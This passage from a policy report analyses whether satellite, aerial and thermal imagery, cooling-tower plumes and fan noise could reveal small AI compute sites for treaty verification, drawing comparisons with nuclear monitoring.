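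The growth is little evidence of whether anyone could find a small site. The team prioritises the sites with the most computing capacity, and warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of it. It also learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media before turning to images. For example, after the *New York Times* alerted the researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A 1 MW site in an existing building involves no land clearing and may not resemble any other site.

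### Checking what companies claim

Images are more useful when the observer already has an address and a claim to test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares official statements about two large sites with pictures of them.

The first is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in October 2024, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and what seems to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. But it also delayed its target from opening in the third quarter of 2025 to finishing an initial phase in December 2026, and the later date fits the images much better.

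Images of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, show both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which analysts have to count separately. Epoch AI calculated roughly 200 to 500 MW for the site, compared with an expected capacity of 300 MW. That range is narrow enough to confirm the site's general scale, but too wide to detect an operator understating its power by a third.

Counting gas turbines produced a much clearer result at the same site. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The count was decisive because the permit limited the number of turbines, so nobody had to infer anything about the computers inside.

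A regulator could apply the same idea to cooling by asking operators to declare their outdoor units along with their chips. Inspectors could then compare the declaration with a photograph, even at a 1 MW site. Extra chillers would be a good reason to question the operator, although the surplus capacity in Omaha suggests that there might be an innocent explanation.

The Federation of American Scientists limits its analysis to sites of at least 50–100 MW. It considers images well suited to following construction but not to finding data centres from scratch, even large ones. Smaller data centres can occupy ordinary commercial buildings and may have none of the features analysts look for.

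### Cooling equipment at 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW

Koopmanschap and Barten consider progressively smaller sites to find the size at which those features disappear. The table shows the equipment they expect alongside their figures for ordinary buildings, which come from a 2018 US government survey. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes an office needs about 100 watts of cooling per square metre of floor.

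| IT power | Expected outdoor equipment | US commercial buildings with equipment of that kind | Office space needing as much cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers | 43% of those above 18,500 m²; 3% of the rest | About 100,000 m² |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% (central chillers of any type) | About 10,000 m² |
| 100 kW | Condensers of direct-expansion units | 43% (packaged air-conditioning units) | About 1,000 m² |
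| 16 kW | One or two small condensers | As for 100 kW | About 160 m² |

A 10 MW site might be recognisable because its cooling equipment would be unusually large for its building. The computers and the rest of the facility fit into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but need as much cooling as an office complex fifty times that size. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tall cooling towers standing in rows on the ground, unlike the small rooftop models on some commercial buildings.

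A cooling tower alone would not identify a small AI compute site. Three per cent of smaller buildings have one, which is 30,000 in every million, so an analyst has to compare the size of the towers with that of the building. The array might also be small. A single fan like those in Omaha handles about 15 MW, so one tower of that type could cool the entire 10 MW example site.

New AI sites may use dry coolers instead of cooling towers, as the 10.4 MW design for AMD's Helios racks does. This probably makes a site easier to notice, because about 140 fans beside a building of 2,000 square metres would look at least as odd as a row of towers. However, an analyst or program trained to look for towers could miss the site.

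Manufacturers' standard designs for 1 MW sites use air-cooled chillers of a few hundred tons each. A ton of refrigeration is about 3.5 kW, so one 300-ton chiller removes just over 1 MW of heat, and a site might have two or three, including a spare. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use the same machines. Only 3% of US commercial buildings have chillers, but those buildings contain 19% of the floor space, so chillers are more common on large buildings than on small ones.

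Koopmanschap and Barten call a chiller plant on a small or medium-sized commercial building unremarkable. This may be slightly too pessimistic for a stand-alone site. At the density they assume for 10 MW, 1 MW of computers would fit into 200 square metres but need as much cooling as 10,000 square metres of offices. An analyst who measured the roof as well as the chillers might notice the mismatch. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and some small factories also need a lot of cooling for their size. If the computers occupied one floor of a large office block or a corner of a factory, the chillers would not look out of proportion to the building.

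A 100 kW site holds about a hundred H100s and fits in a 12-metre container. Vertiv's product for this size has two to six indoor cooling units connected to outdoor condensers, which look the same as those of commercial air conditioners with equal capacity. Nearly half of US commercial buildings have packaged units of this general kind. Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing distinctive on the outside of sites this size. The 16 kW example site is about a sixth of the size and needs about as much cooling as a small dental practice.

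### Testing an image classifier

Koopmanschap and Barten support their analysis with results from Joshua Clymer, who built a program to classify buildings in satellite images as data centres or not. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

The misses are consistent with cooling equipment becoming ordinary somewhere below 10 MW, but four cases are too few to show where. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about once in 16 attempts. Missing all four is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as high as 53%. The sample also had no data centre between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show how the program would perform at 5 MW.

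Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis. They think it shows that a site of that size can be detected, but leaves open how small a site a more determined effort could find. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected ones with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

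A search program also has to avoid flagging the wrong buildings, but Koopmanschap and Barten report only how many data centres Clymer's program recognised. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, each million buildings searched would produce 1,000 false alarms, which inspectors could work through. To catch 1 MW sites, however, the program would have to flag buildings with a few chillers on the roof, and 30,000 buildings in every million have chillers.

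Even a correct match would show only that a building is a data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest that cooling may be the main feature distinguishing data centres from other industrial buildings in satellite images, but they think the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. A bank or telephone company may have its own 1 MW server hall with the same rooftop chillers as an AI site.

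### What could better images and intelligence agencies add?

Sharper images would help most with counting and measuring. According to the Federation of American Scientists, analysts can identify the main features of a large data centre at a resolution of 50 cm, but the small fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 cm. At 30 cm, one of the Omaha tower fans is about 18 pixels wide and a 90 cm chiller fan is only three. Drones and aircraft can take pictures at a resolution of a few centimetres and photograph walls from the side, which would help with designs like Amazon's.

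Such pictures could have prevented the Fairwater mistake. They would help less in finding 1 MW sites, because a chiller that cools servers is the same product as one that cools hospital wards. Koopmanschap and Barten make this point about aircraft, which give a more precise view of the same exterior.

Images can sometimes show whether the equipment is running. Epoch AI used coloured smears on cooling tower fans as part of its evidence that one building at Huawei's Horinger site was operating. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour. The smears can be seen on large tower fans but would hardly show on a fan three pixels wide.

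Older pictures of the same address may be more useful at small sites. If three new chillers appear on a warehouse that had none, something inside has started to produce a lot of heat. Analysts would have to allow for ordinary renovations and new cold stores, but it is much rarer for a building to gain its first chillers than to have them already. Electricity records would provide a separate check, since a building that looks normal from above may still use an unusual amount of power.

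Koopmanschap and Barten do not treat 10 MW as a firm limit, partly because intelligence agencies may have better sensors than the public. The agencies' other sources probably matter more at small sites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues list informants, intercepted communications and hacking among the ways a state could look for violations without the other side's cooperation. They treat satellite and aerial images as a supplement because these are too easy to evade to rely on alone, and consider them most useful for deciding which sites to inspect. They also expect searches based on images and inspections to become harder as developers spread training over many small clusters, but think whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip could still work.

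Nuclear inspections already combine satellite imagery with intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency has its own satellite image analysts, but it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, as Baker and colleagues point out. An AI verifier would probably depend on similar tips for sites of about 1 MW. Two rooftop chillers would not be enough to find the right building in a large city. But if the verifier already had an informant's tip or a sales record for a building declared as furniture storage, the same two chillers would be a good reason to send an inspector.

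## Can thermal imaging detect a small site?

An ordinary photograph can show that a building has chillers on its roof, but rarely whether they are running. A thermal image often can, because running equipment is warmer than its surroundings. Thermal images also don't depend on daylight. The sharpest commercial thermal satellites could probably detect the running equipment at a 10 MW site, and at a 1 MW site on a clear night. The 16 kW site is too small to detect with any satellite whose thermal images the public can buy or download.

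### What a thermal camera measures

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and emits more as it gets warmer. Thermal imaging measures this radiation, mostly at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, where objects near room temperature emit strongly and the atmosphere is fairly transparent. According to *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025), the "heat" in such images is the radiative temperature of surfaces, not the air temperature.

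Data centres release nearly all their heat into moving air. Clear air is almost transparent at the wavelengths a thermal camera uses, so it emits very little that the camera can detect. *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Hui Zhang, 2000), a study of how satellites could help enforce a ban on producing nuclear weapons material, explains that a thermal image shows the foggy part of a cooling tower's plume but not the clear, warm air beyond it. Water droplets radiate across the whole range of wavelengths, while water vapour radiates only at certain wavelengths, which cooler vapour higher up absorbs.

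The exhaust from a chiller or dry cooler contains no droplets. A thermal image from above shows the fan blades, grilles, casings and coils beneath the exhaust, which has warmed them.

### How much of 1 MW shows up?

Suppose the 1 MW example site warms its exhaust air by 10 °C, and this air keeps 200 square metres of cooler surface 10 °C above surroundings at 20 °C. That is a generous area for a few chillers. A perfect emitter radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so each square metre gives off this much more than its surroundings:

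5.67 × 10<sup>-8</sup> × (303<sup>4</sup> − 293<sup>4</sup>) ≈ 60 watts

Over 200 square metres, that comes to 12 kW, or about 1% of the heat the site releases. The rest leaves in the air. A proportional surface at the 16 kW site would be 3.2 square metres and radiate an extra 190 watts, about as much as two incandescent light bulbs.

The equipment's brightness in a thermal image is a poor guide to the site's power use. If the fans moved twice as much air, the air would warm by only 5 °C and the thermal signal would halve, even with the same computers running inside.

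Sites with warm liquid cooling may be easier to see in winter. Nvidia's Rubin servers can return coolant at about 55 °C. If an operator kept it that hot on a 5 °C night, the fans could turn slowly and the exhaust might leave at 40 °C. The same 200 square metres would then radiate 41 kW more than their surroundings, over three times as much as before. A verifier can't count on this, though, because operators often keep their coolant at a lower temperature.

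### Pixel size

Each pixel in a satellite image has a single value, an average over everything inside it. Landsat 8, a US government satellite, has thermal pixels 100 metres wide. The warm equipment of the 1 MW site fills 2% of one, so it raises the pixel's temperature by very little:

200 m² × 10 °C ÷ 10,000 m² = 0.2 °C

HotSat-2, owned by the British company SatVu, has pixels 3.5 metres wide. The same equipment would cover about 16 pixels, and all except those on the edges would show the full 10 °C difference.

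The table shows the same calculation for all three example sites. The calculation assumes that the area of the warm surface scales with IT power, which gives 2,000 square metres for the largest site, and that the surface falls within as few pixels as possible.

| Satellite instrument | Pixel width | 16 kW site | 1 MW site | 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS (enhanced grid) | 500 m | 0.0001 °C | 0.01 °C | 0.1 °C |
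| Landsat 8 | 100 m | 0.003 °C | 0.2 °C | 2 °C |
| SDGSAT-1 | 30 m | 0.04 °C | 2 °C | 10 °C in about 2 pixels |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 2.6 °C in one pixel | 10 °C in about 16 pixels | 10 °C in about 160 pixels |

Hui Zhang's method compares such signals with an instrument's detection threshold, which is the pixel area multiplied by the smallest temperature difference the sensor can measure. The threshold was 7,000–14,000 m²·°C for Landsat 5, 2,000–4,000 for Landsat 7, and 1,600 for ASTER, an instrument launched in 1999. The 1 MW site has a signal of 200 × 10 = 2,000 m²·°C, so in theory ASTER could have registered it.

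In practice, an analyst would have had no reason to notice the extra heat. The thresholds account for sensor noise but not for differences on the ground. Neighbouring pixels in a town can easily differ by several degrees because one contains a park and the other a car park, so even the 2 °C that the 10 MW site adds to a Landsat pixel is within the ordinary variation.

With 3.5-metre pixels, dilution is no longer the difficulty for the two larger sites, but the 16 kW site's condenser would still be smaller than one pixel. If it sat where the corners of four pixels meet, each would appear about 0.7 °C warmer.

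Thermal pixels are large because thermal radiation has a long wavelength. Zhang explains that it is about 20 times that of visible light, so a telescope needs to be 20 times as wide to give an equally sharp image from the same height. HotSat-2 partly avoids this problem by using the mid-wave infrared, at shorter wavelengths of 3.7 to 5 micrometres, but a surface near room temperature emits only about 1% of its radiation in that band.

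### Which thermal satellites are operating?

Few satellites have thermal pixels small enough to separate one building from the next. SatVu's first such satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to the *HotSat / SatVu* entry in eoPortal, a catalogue of satellite missions. The company then had no thermal satellite in service until HotSat-2 began commercial operations in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). The first pictures from HotSat-3 followed in December, as SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported. SatVu plans seven satellites, which together could photograph any building several times a day.

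Other thermal satellites cover much more ground in less detail. Landsat and MODIS, a NASA instrument, have provided decades of free images, and China's SDGSAT-1 offers sharper ones. Greece recently gained thermal satellites for spotting wildfires. Their first image, shown in ESA's *Hellenic Fire System achieves first light*, covers the whole Athens area and several islands, which indicates the scale at which such systems work.

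Intelligence agencies may have had sharper thermal images for decades. Zhang noted in 2000 that American KH-12 satellites reportedly carried thermal cameras, and calculated that their pixels could be as small as two metres if they shared the main telescope. Pixels of that size would distinguish a single chiller, but the condenser of the 16 kW site would still be smaller than one pixel.

### Sun, metal, cloud and wind

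Sunlight is the largest source of confusion by day. At noon in summer the sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, so 200 square metres of dark roof can absorb well over 100 kW, while the example site's coolers emit 12 kW of extra radiation. One of the first HotSat-1 pictures showed heat spreading from car parks in Las Vegas. *HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulates surface temperatures in cities, includes a Landsat image of Detroit taken just after midday in July, which is about the worst time to look for a warm chiller.

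Night images avoid most of this, but not all, because roofs, roads and ponds lose the day's heat at different rates, depending on their material and exposure to wind. Zhang concludes that reliably detecting a warm roof takes a larger temperature rise than the sensor's threshold suggests. The hours before dawn are best because sun-warmed surfaces have had the longest to cool.

Surfaces also differ in emissivity, the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that they give off at the same temperature. Concrete and most paints are above 0.9, but bare metal can be 0.2 or lower. With an emissivity of 0.2, a metal casing 10 °C above its surroundings would add about 12 watts per square metre instead of 60, and it would also reflect the cold night sky. In eoPortal's night image from a test flight of SatVu's camera over Birkenhead in England, the darkest objects are probably buildings with metal roofs.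 An analyst who read the image as a temperature map would take them for the coldest buildings in the docks. *HeatMat* likewise suggests that its simulated temperatures differ from Landsat's because corrections for emissivity and the atmosphere are missing.

Thermal cameras cannot see through cloud. Landsat 8 passes over the same place every 16 days, so where half the passes are cloudy it provides about one usable image a month. Wind affects the coolers less, since their fans already blow air across them, but it cools a slightly warm roof and scatters a plume.

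Repeated imaging can make up for some of these gaps, because AI training takes weeks or months. Zhang similarly argues that a satellite that returns every few days is frequent enough to monitor reactors, which need more than a month to produce useful plutonium. An analyst can also compare images of the same building over time. Office air conditioning usually slows down at night and at weekends, while a chiller that is warm before dawn every Sunday in January is removing heat from some constant source. This pattern would not rule out hospitals, cold stores, telephone exchanges or data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

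### Images from Rockdale and Vineland

The best-known thermal image of a computing site shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that is far larger than the examples here. SatVu (2025) published the image, which has 3.5-metre pixels. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out, and SatVu says the image clearly shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. SatVu did not name the mine, but the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale is home to the Riot Platforms mine, which uses 700 MW. The article also dates the image to 2023, before HotSat-1 failed, although SatVu released it in December 2025.

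A 700 MW mine has 70 times the power of the largest example site and about 44,000 times that of the smallest. The image is good evidence that a camera with 3.5-metre resolution can tell running equipment from idle equipment, although SatVu has an obvious interest in showing its camera at its best. The same should hold for a few chillers at a 1 MW site, because the calculation above depends more on the size and warmth of each unit than on the site's total power. However, nobody appears to have published such an image of a site that small.

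SatVu's later examples, in *First light, real insight* (2026), are also very large sites. It presents HotSat-2 images of three energy plants, including a night image of a gas plant in Western Australia, which the company judged to be running at half capacity. Another image shows a refinery in Cuba two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. At plants like these, an analyst can estimate activity by counting the hot units. At a small site with two or three chillers, one of them a spare, an analyst can tell very little from that count about how heavily the computers are being used.

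On 9 March 2026, SynMax, a company that sells information about energy projects, flew a thermal drone over a smaller site in Vineland, New Jersey, where the cloud computing company Nebius plans six data centre buildings of 50 MW each. Industry reports listed the first building as operational since October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that this building looked finished and had all its rooftop cooling installed, but every unit was uniformly cold. The second building, also listed as operational, was still a steel frame.

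SynMax concluded that the first building had no power. The images support a slightly weaker conclusion, that it was using far less than 50 MW. A few test racks would use perhaps 1% of the capacity, and their heat might show on one cooling unit out of dozens or not at all. The survey is still a useful model for a verifier, because an ordinary photograph of the same roof would have supported the false report. If a treaty required an operator to shut down a known site, verifiers would similarly need to determine whether the site was still running.

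### Do data centres warm the ground around them?

Studies published in 2026 conflict on whether satellites can detect the heat of data centres in the surrounding land. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026) used MODIS surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 on a 500-metre grid. The researchers started with more than 11,000 data centres and kept the 8,472 outside dense cities, so that other urban heat would not distort the result. They compared the temperature after each site opened with the average of the preceding years. They found a mean rise of 2.07 °C, ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C at individual sites. The rise was at least 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away.

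If servers caused that warming, even free satellite data could reveal sites of about 10 MW. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the data-centre advisory group Uptime Institute, Judge (2026) notes that most of the sites were around 10–20 MW and older than the AI boom. Judge argues that they release too little heat to explain the warming, and that the measured rise is abrupt even though operators fill sites gradually. Judge also argues that sun-warmed concrete roofs and car parks would be enough to explain it.

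A rough calculation supports Judge. A circle with a radius of 4.5 km covers 64 square kilometres. Each square metre of ground radiates about 5.7 watts more for every degree it warms, so keeping the whole circle 1 °C warmer would take about 360 MW just to replace the extra heat radiated. That is 18 to 36 times the full output of a 10–20 MW site, and most of that output rises into the air without warming the ground.

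A second study, led by Jiawei Jing and summarised in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026), found little sign of the effect. Jing's team compared 13 years of thermal images of 12 data centres near Tokyo with images of control sites. By day, the ground was 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after a data centre opened, because modern roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when waste heat should be most noticeable, the change was negligible directly over the buildings and less than 0.3 °C across clusters several kilometres wide. The team calculated that the larger effect would need 6 to 43 times as much heat as the buildings can release.

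Jing's team found that in dry and continental climates, night-time warming began during construction, before anyone had installed a server, as it does at warehouses. This is probably the most important result for a verifier, because it suggests that a step increase in ground temperature marks a new building rather than the computers inside. Jing works for a development corporation, which is a reason to want other groups to repeat the study. But the energy calculation is simple enough for anyone to check, and it makes the 2 °C figure very hard to attribute to servers.

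### The nuclear precedent

The same problem has arisen in nuclear verification, where the facilities are much hotter. Around 2000, Hui Zhang and the physicist Frank von Hippel studied whether commercial satellites could monitor compliance with a treaty to stop the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. They considered warm roofs, warm water and tower plumes. Zhang's 2000 study summarises their findings.

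The clearest warm roofs belonged to a uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. It used gaseous diffusion, in which thousands of compressors force uranium gas through porous barriers, and it drew 2,260 MW at full capacity. Its three process buildings covered about 350,000 square metres, so each square metre gave off around 6 kW. The roofs were large enough to fill several of Landsat 5's 120-metre-wide thermal pixels and show up clearly in a March 1994 image.

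Results were worse at the Chinese plant at Lanzhou, which used the same process and drew up to about 86 MW. Its main building was 600 metres long but only 60 metres wide, half the width of a Landsat 5 thermal pixel. Zhang found no evident sign of heat in an image from February 1989. The plant might have been idle that day, or its roof might have been too narrow for the sensor. Zhang expected Landsat 7 and ASTER to be able to detect the plant.

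Reactors that release warm water were easier to observe. A cooling pond needs two to eight square kilometres to get rid of 1,000 MW of heat, which is large enough to be seen even with coarse pixels. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Landsat 5 images showed that warm water had stopped flowing into the pond the four reactors shared, which meant that all four had shut down. At the Soviet plutonium complex at Mayak, a plume of discharged water was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake in 1987, and up to 15 °C warmer in 1993. Zhang also thought that newer satellites would probably detect the warm water that two Indian research reactors, of 40 and 100 MW, release into a bay.

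Tower plumes gave mixed results. The plumes at Portsmouth appear in a thermal image from February 1991. For the British enrichment plant at Capenhurst, Zhang estimated a signal of 800 m²·°C at the top of each tower. Five towers in one Landsat 5 pixel would reach the sensor's threshold only if the visible plumes spread to about four times the area of the tower tops. In the one direct test at a smaller site, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compared Landsat 5 images of a 60 MW research reactor at Brookhaven, New York, from one day when it was running and one when it was not, and found no convincing difference.

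| Site | Power or heat | Multiple of a 10 MW load | Camera | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth enrichment plant | 2,260 MW | 226 | Landsat 5, 120 m pixels | Warm roofs and plumes visible |
| Rockdale bitcoin mine | About 700 MW | 70 | HotSat-1, 3.5 m pixels | Active and dormant parts distinguishable |
| Lanzhou enrichment plant | Up to 86 MW | 9 | Landsat 5, 120 m pixels | No evident heat; possibly idle |
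| Brookhaven reactor | 60 MW | 6 | Landsat 5, 120 m pixels | No convincing difference |
| Vineland building | 50 MW planned | 5 | Drone | Uniformly cold; judged not running |

A small AI site uses about as much power per square metre of floor as the Portsmouth diffusion plant did. The 10 MW example site fits into 2,000 square metres, or 5 kW per square metre. But its roof would cover only a seventh of a Landsat 5 thermal pixel and would be much cooler than Portsmouth's. The gas in a diffusion plant is typically above 70 °C, so the building around it has to stay hot. Operators of AI sites keep server rooms at temperatures people can work in and send the heat outside through pipes and ducts, so the roof of a data hall may be little warmer than that of a heated office.

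Centrifuge plants are a closer comparison. They also enrich uranium, but they are small, use much less energy and need no special cooling equipment. Zhang calculated that detecting their warm roofs would require 20-metre pixels and a sensitivity of 0.1 °C, and concluded that no commercial satellite of the time met these requirements. Zhang relied on on-site inspections for these plants.

Heat released into deep, open water is even harder to detect. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that even 150–200 MW released on the seabed, about 35 metres down, would usually change the surface temperature by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C, except in shallow, calm water. Satellites have tracked warm water from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 km, but that plant discharges at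 a single point on the surface. HotSat-2 would not help much, because it lacks two longer-wavelength channels needed to measure sea temperature accurately. A 10 MW site would release only 5 to 7% of the heat in the study, so a verifier is unlikely to find it from the surface temperature of open water.

### Thermal images from close range

A drone or hand-held thermal camera solves the problem of pixel size. At 10 cm per pixel, the 3.2 square metres of warm equipment at the 16 kW site would cover about 320 pixels. The camera could show that a condenser was running hard on a freezing night, but not whether the heat came from AI servers, a restaurant's cold room or a cannabis farm.

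Police in the United States have used thermal cameras for the last of these. In 1992, federal agents scanned a house in Oregon from a parked car and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. The scan helped them get a search warrant, and they found more than 100 cannabis plants growing under lamps. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that the scan was itself a search and required a warrant. The case shows that a thermal camera can detect the heat from a few rooms of equipment from across the street. The ruling also means that American authorities generally can't scan house after house without a warrant in the hope of finding a small site.

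## When do cooling systems produce visible plumes or noise?

A cooling tower can produce a plume of fog visible from far away, mostly in cold or damp weather. Chillers and dry coolers produce no fog, but neighbours may hear their fans and compressors. A plume can draw attention to a 10 MW site, and noise to a 1 MW site, but neither plumes nor noise are a good measure of how much heat a site releases.

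### How tower exhaust turns to fog

Air leaving a cooling tower has just passed through falling water, so it is warm and usually saturated, meaning it holds as much water vapour as air at that temperature can. Colder air can hold much less, so when the exhaust mixes with cold outdoor air, the excess vapour condenses into droplets.

ASHRAE's *Cooling Towers*, a handbook chapter, gives a simple test for whether a tower's exhaust will form fog. An engineer plots the outdoor air and the exhaust as two points on a chart of temperature against moisture, then joins them with a straight line that represents every possible mixture of the two. Fog forms if part of the line lies above the saturation curve, which shows the most vapour that air can hold at each temperature. Because the curve gets steeper as the temperature rises, two streams of clear air can form fog when they mix.

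The table works through a winter and a summer case at sea level, with moisture in grams of water per kilogram of dry air.

| | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air | 0 °C, 80% humidity: 3.0 g | 30 °C, 40% humidity: 10.6 g |
| Tower exhaust | 25 °C, saturated: 20.1 g | 30 °C, saturated: 27.2 g |
| Equal mixture of the two | 12.5 °C: 11.5 g | 30 °C: 18.9 g |
| Most vapour that air can hold at the mixture's temperature | 9.0 g | 27.2 g |
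| Result | 2.5 g too much, so fog forms | About 70% humidity, so no fog forms |

Condensation releases heat, which warms the winter mixture by about 2 °C and lets it hold a little more vapour. About 1 g of water per kilogram of air still condenses into droplets, making the plume denser than most natural fog. In the summer case, every mixture is at 30 °C and contains less vapour than the saturation limit of 27.2 g per kilogram, so the plume is invisible from the start.

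At 80% outdoor humidity, the winter fog disappears once each kilogram of exhaust has mixed with about 12 kg of outdoor air. At 95% humidity, that would take about 50 kg. A tower cooling the same computers can therefore have a much longer plume on a damp day than on a dry one.

### What a plume reveals

A lasting plume above a cooling tower is strong evidence that wet equipment is releasing heat, but it doesn't show that the heat comes from computers. A plume that persists through winter nights suggests a load that runs constantly, as does a chiller that appears warm in thermal images taken on those nights.

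The size of a plume is a poor guide to the heat load. In *Cooling tower plume abatement and plume modeling*, Li and Flynn (2021) describe a study that found that a plume's visible volume depends on the width of the tower and on the temperature and humidity of the exhaust and outdoor air, but not on how fast the exhaust leaves. If a fan slowed to half speed and the exhaust stayed at 25 °C, the tower would release half as much heat, but the plume would have about the same volume.

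The absence of a plume is even weaker evidence. In the summer case, a 10 MW site could run its towers at full load without a visible plume. The two smaller example sites would probably not have towers, and a new 10 MW site may use dry coolers instead. Coolers that wet the incoming air on hot days also rarely produce fog. According to ASHRAE, they typically run dry below a threshold outdoor temperature between 10 and 21 °C, and fog is most likely in cold weather.

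### Plume abatement

Some operators install towers designed to prevent fog, usually because fog can reduce visibility on roads and bridges, droplets can freeze on road surfaces, or neighbours may dislike the sight of a plume. According to ASHRAE, the most practical solution is often to place the tower where a plume will not bother anyone, but a site next to a motorway may not have that option.

The usual equipment is a wet/dry tower, which adds a dry coil to the normal wet section. Hot water in the coil warms some outdoor air without adding moisture, and this air mixes with the saturated exhaust before leaving the tower. In the winter case above, exhaust at 25 °C would cause no fog if its relative humidity were about 72% or lower. Mixing two kilograms of saturated exhaust with one kilogram of outdoor air warmed to 25 °C would just meet that limit.

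Manufacturers have built wet/dry (hybrid) towers since the 1960s. The dry coils make them expensive, so buyers rarely pay to eliminate every plume. Li and Flynn cite an industry test code under which a typical design still allows a visible plume for 15 to 20% of the year. North London Heat and Power's *Cooling Plant Technology Options*, which compares cooling options for a waste-burning power plant, describes a wet tower's plume as normally visible, while a hybrid tower has none at temperatures down to 0 °C.

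A verifier should therefore not treat an abatement tower as a sign of concealment. There may even be more documentation for it than for an ordinary tower, because the operator may have to explain the design in a planning application.

### How loud is a 1 MW site?

Dry cooling is noticeable by its noise, because it needs many fans to move enough air. Published noise figures are easy to misread because people use decibels (dB) for both sound power and sound pressure. Sound power is all the sound energy a machine emits each second, and it does not depend on where the listener stands. A sound meter measures sound pressure, which falls with distance. On either scale, an increase of 10 dB means ten times as much sound energy, and a second identical machine adds 3 dB. Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels, or dB(A), which give less weight to low frequencies because people hear them less well.

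Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, put the sound power of air-cooled chillers and cooling towers at about 95 to 120 dB. Suppose the chillers at the 1 MW example site have a combined sound power of 107 dB, near the middle of that range. Over flat, open ground the sound spreads out in a hemisphere:

Sound pressure level = sound power level − 20 × log<sub>10</sub>(distance in metres) − 8

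At 100 metres this gives 107 − 40 − 8 = 59 dB. The A-weighted figure for cooling tower fans is about 9 dB lower than the unweighted one. Applying the same correction to the chillers gives 50 dB(A), slightly quieter than a normal conversation.

| Distance | Quietest equipment (95 dB) | Middle of the range (107 dB) | Loudest equipment (120 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 58 dB(A) | 70 dB(A) | 83 dB(A) |
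| 100 m | 38 dB(A) | 50 dB(A) | 63 dB(A) |
| 152 m (500 feet) | 34 dB(A) | 46 dB(A) | 59 dB(A) |
| 500 m | 24 dB(A) | 36 dB(A) | 49 dB(A) |

A draft ordinance from the City of Linn Valley, in the United States, would require data centres to be at least 500 feet from homes and limit their noise at the nearest home to 45 dB(A) at night. The middle case would slightly exceed that limit, while the quietest equipment would be hard to hear.

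Across the range in the table, sound energy varies more than 300-fold for the same computing load. Much of this difference depends on the equipment the operator buys. Halving a fan's speed reduces its sound power by about 15 dB, so a site with more and slower fans can be far quieter. Manufacturers also sell silencers. ECD Online's *Tackling aircon noise in data centres* reports that the cooling company STULZ helped develop one for a data-centre chiller on a city rooftop and measured the result, and that such thorough tests of large cooling equipment are rare.

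The 16 kW site would sound like any other building with air conditioning. If a condenser's noise measures 60 dB(A) at one metre, it falls to 40 dB(A) at ten metres, where traffic on a nearby street would usually drown it out.

### Terrain and weather

Real sites are rarely on flat, open ground. *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (Buxton, 2026) simulates a 100 Hz hum spreading from a data centre under construction in a Pennsylvania river valley. In the model, slopes facing the site were louder than distance alone would predict, because sound reached them both directly and by reflection. Places behind the ridges were much quieter. On clear nights, the air near the ground is often colder than the air above it, which bends sound back down. This added 2 to 3 dB in some places in the model. Trees probably make little difference, because the sound waves are about 3.4 metres long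 and pass around leaves and twigs.

A noise reading at someone's house therefore gives only an imprecise estimate of the machines' sound power. Even with a good model, Bray and Dominici expect predictions at homes to be off by 5 to 8 dB, a factor of three to six in sound energy. A verifier would also have to guess how loud the operator's equipment was per megawatt, which is much more uncertain.

### Steady hums and fan tones

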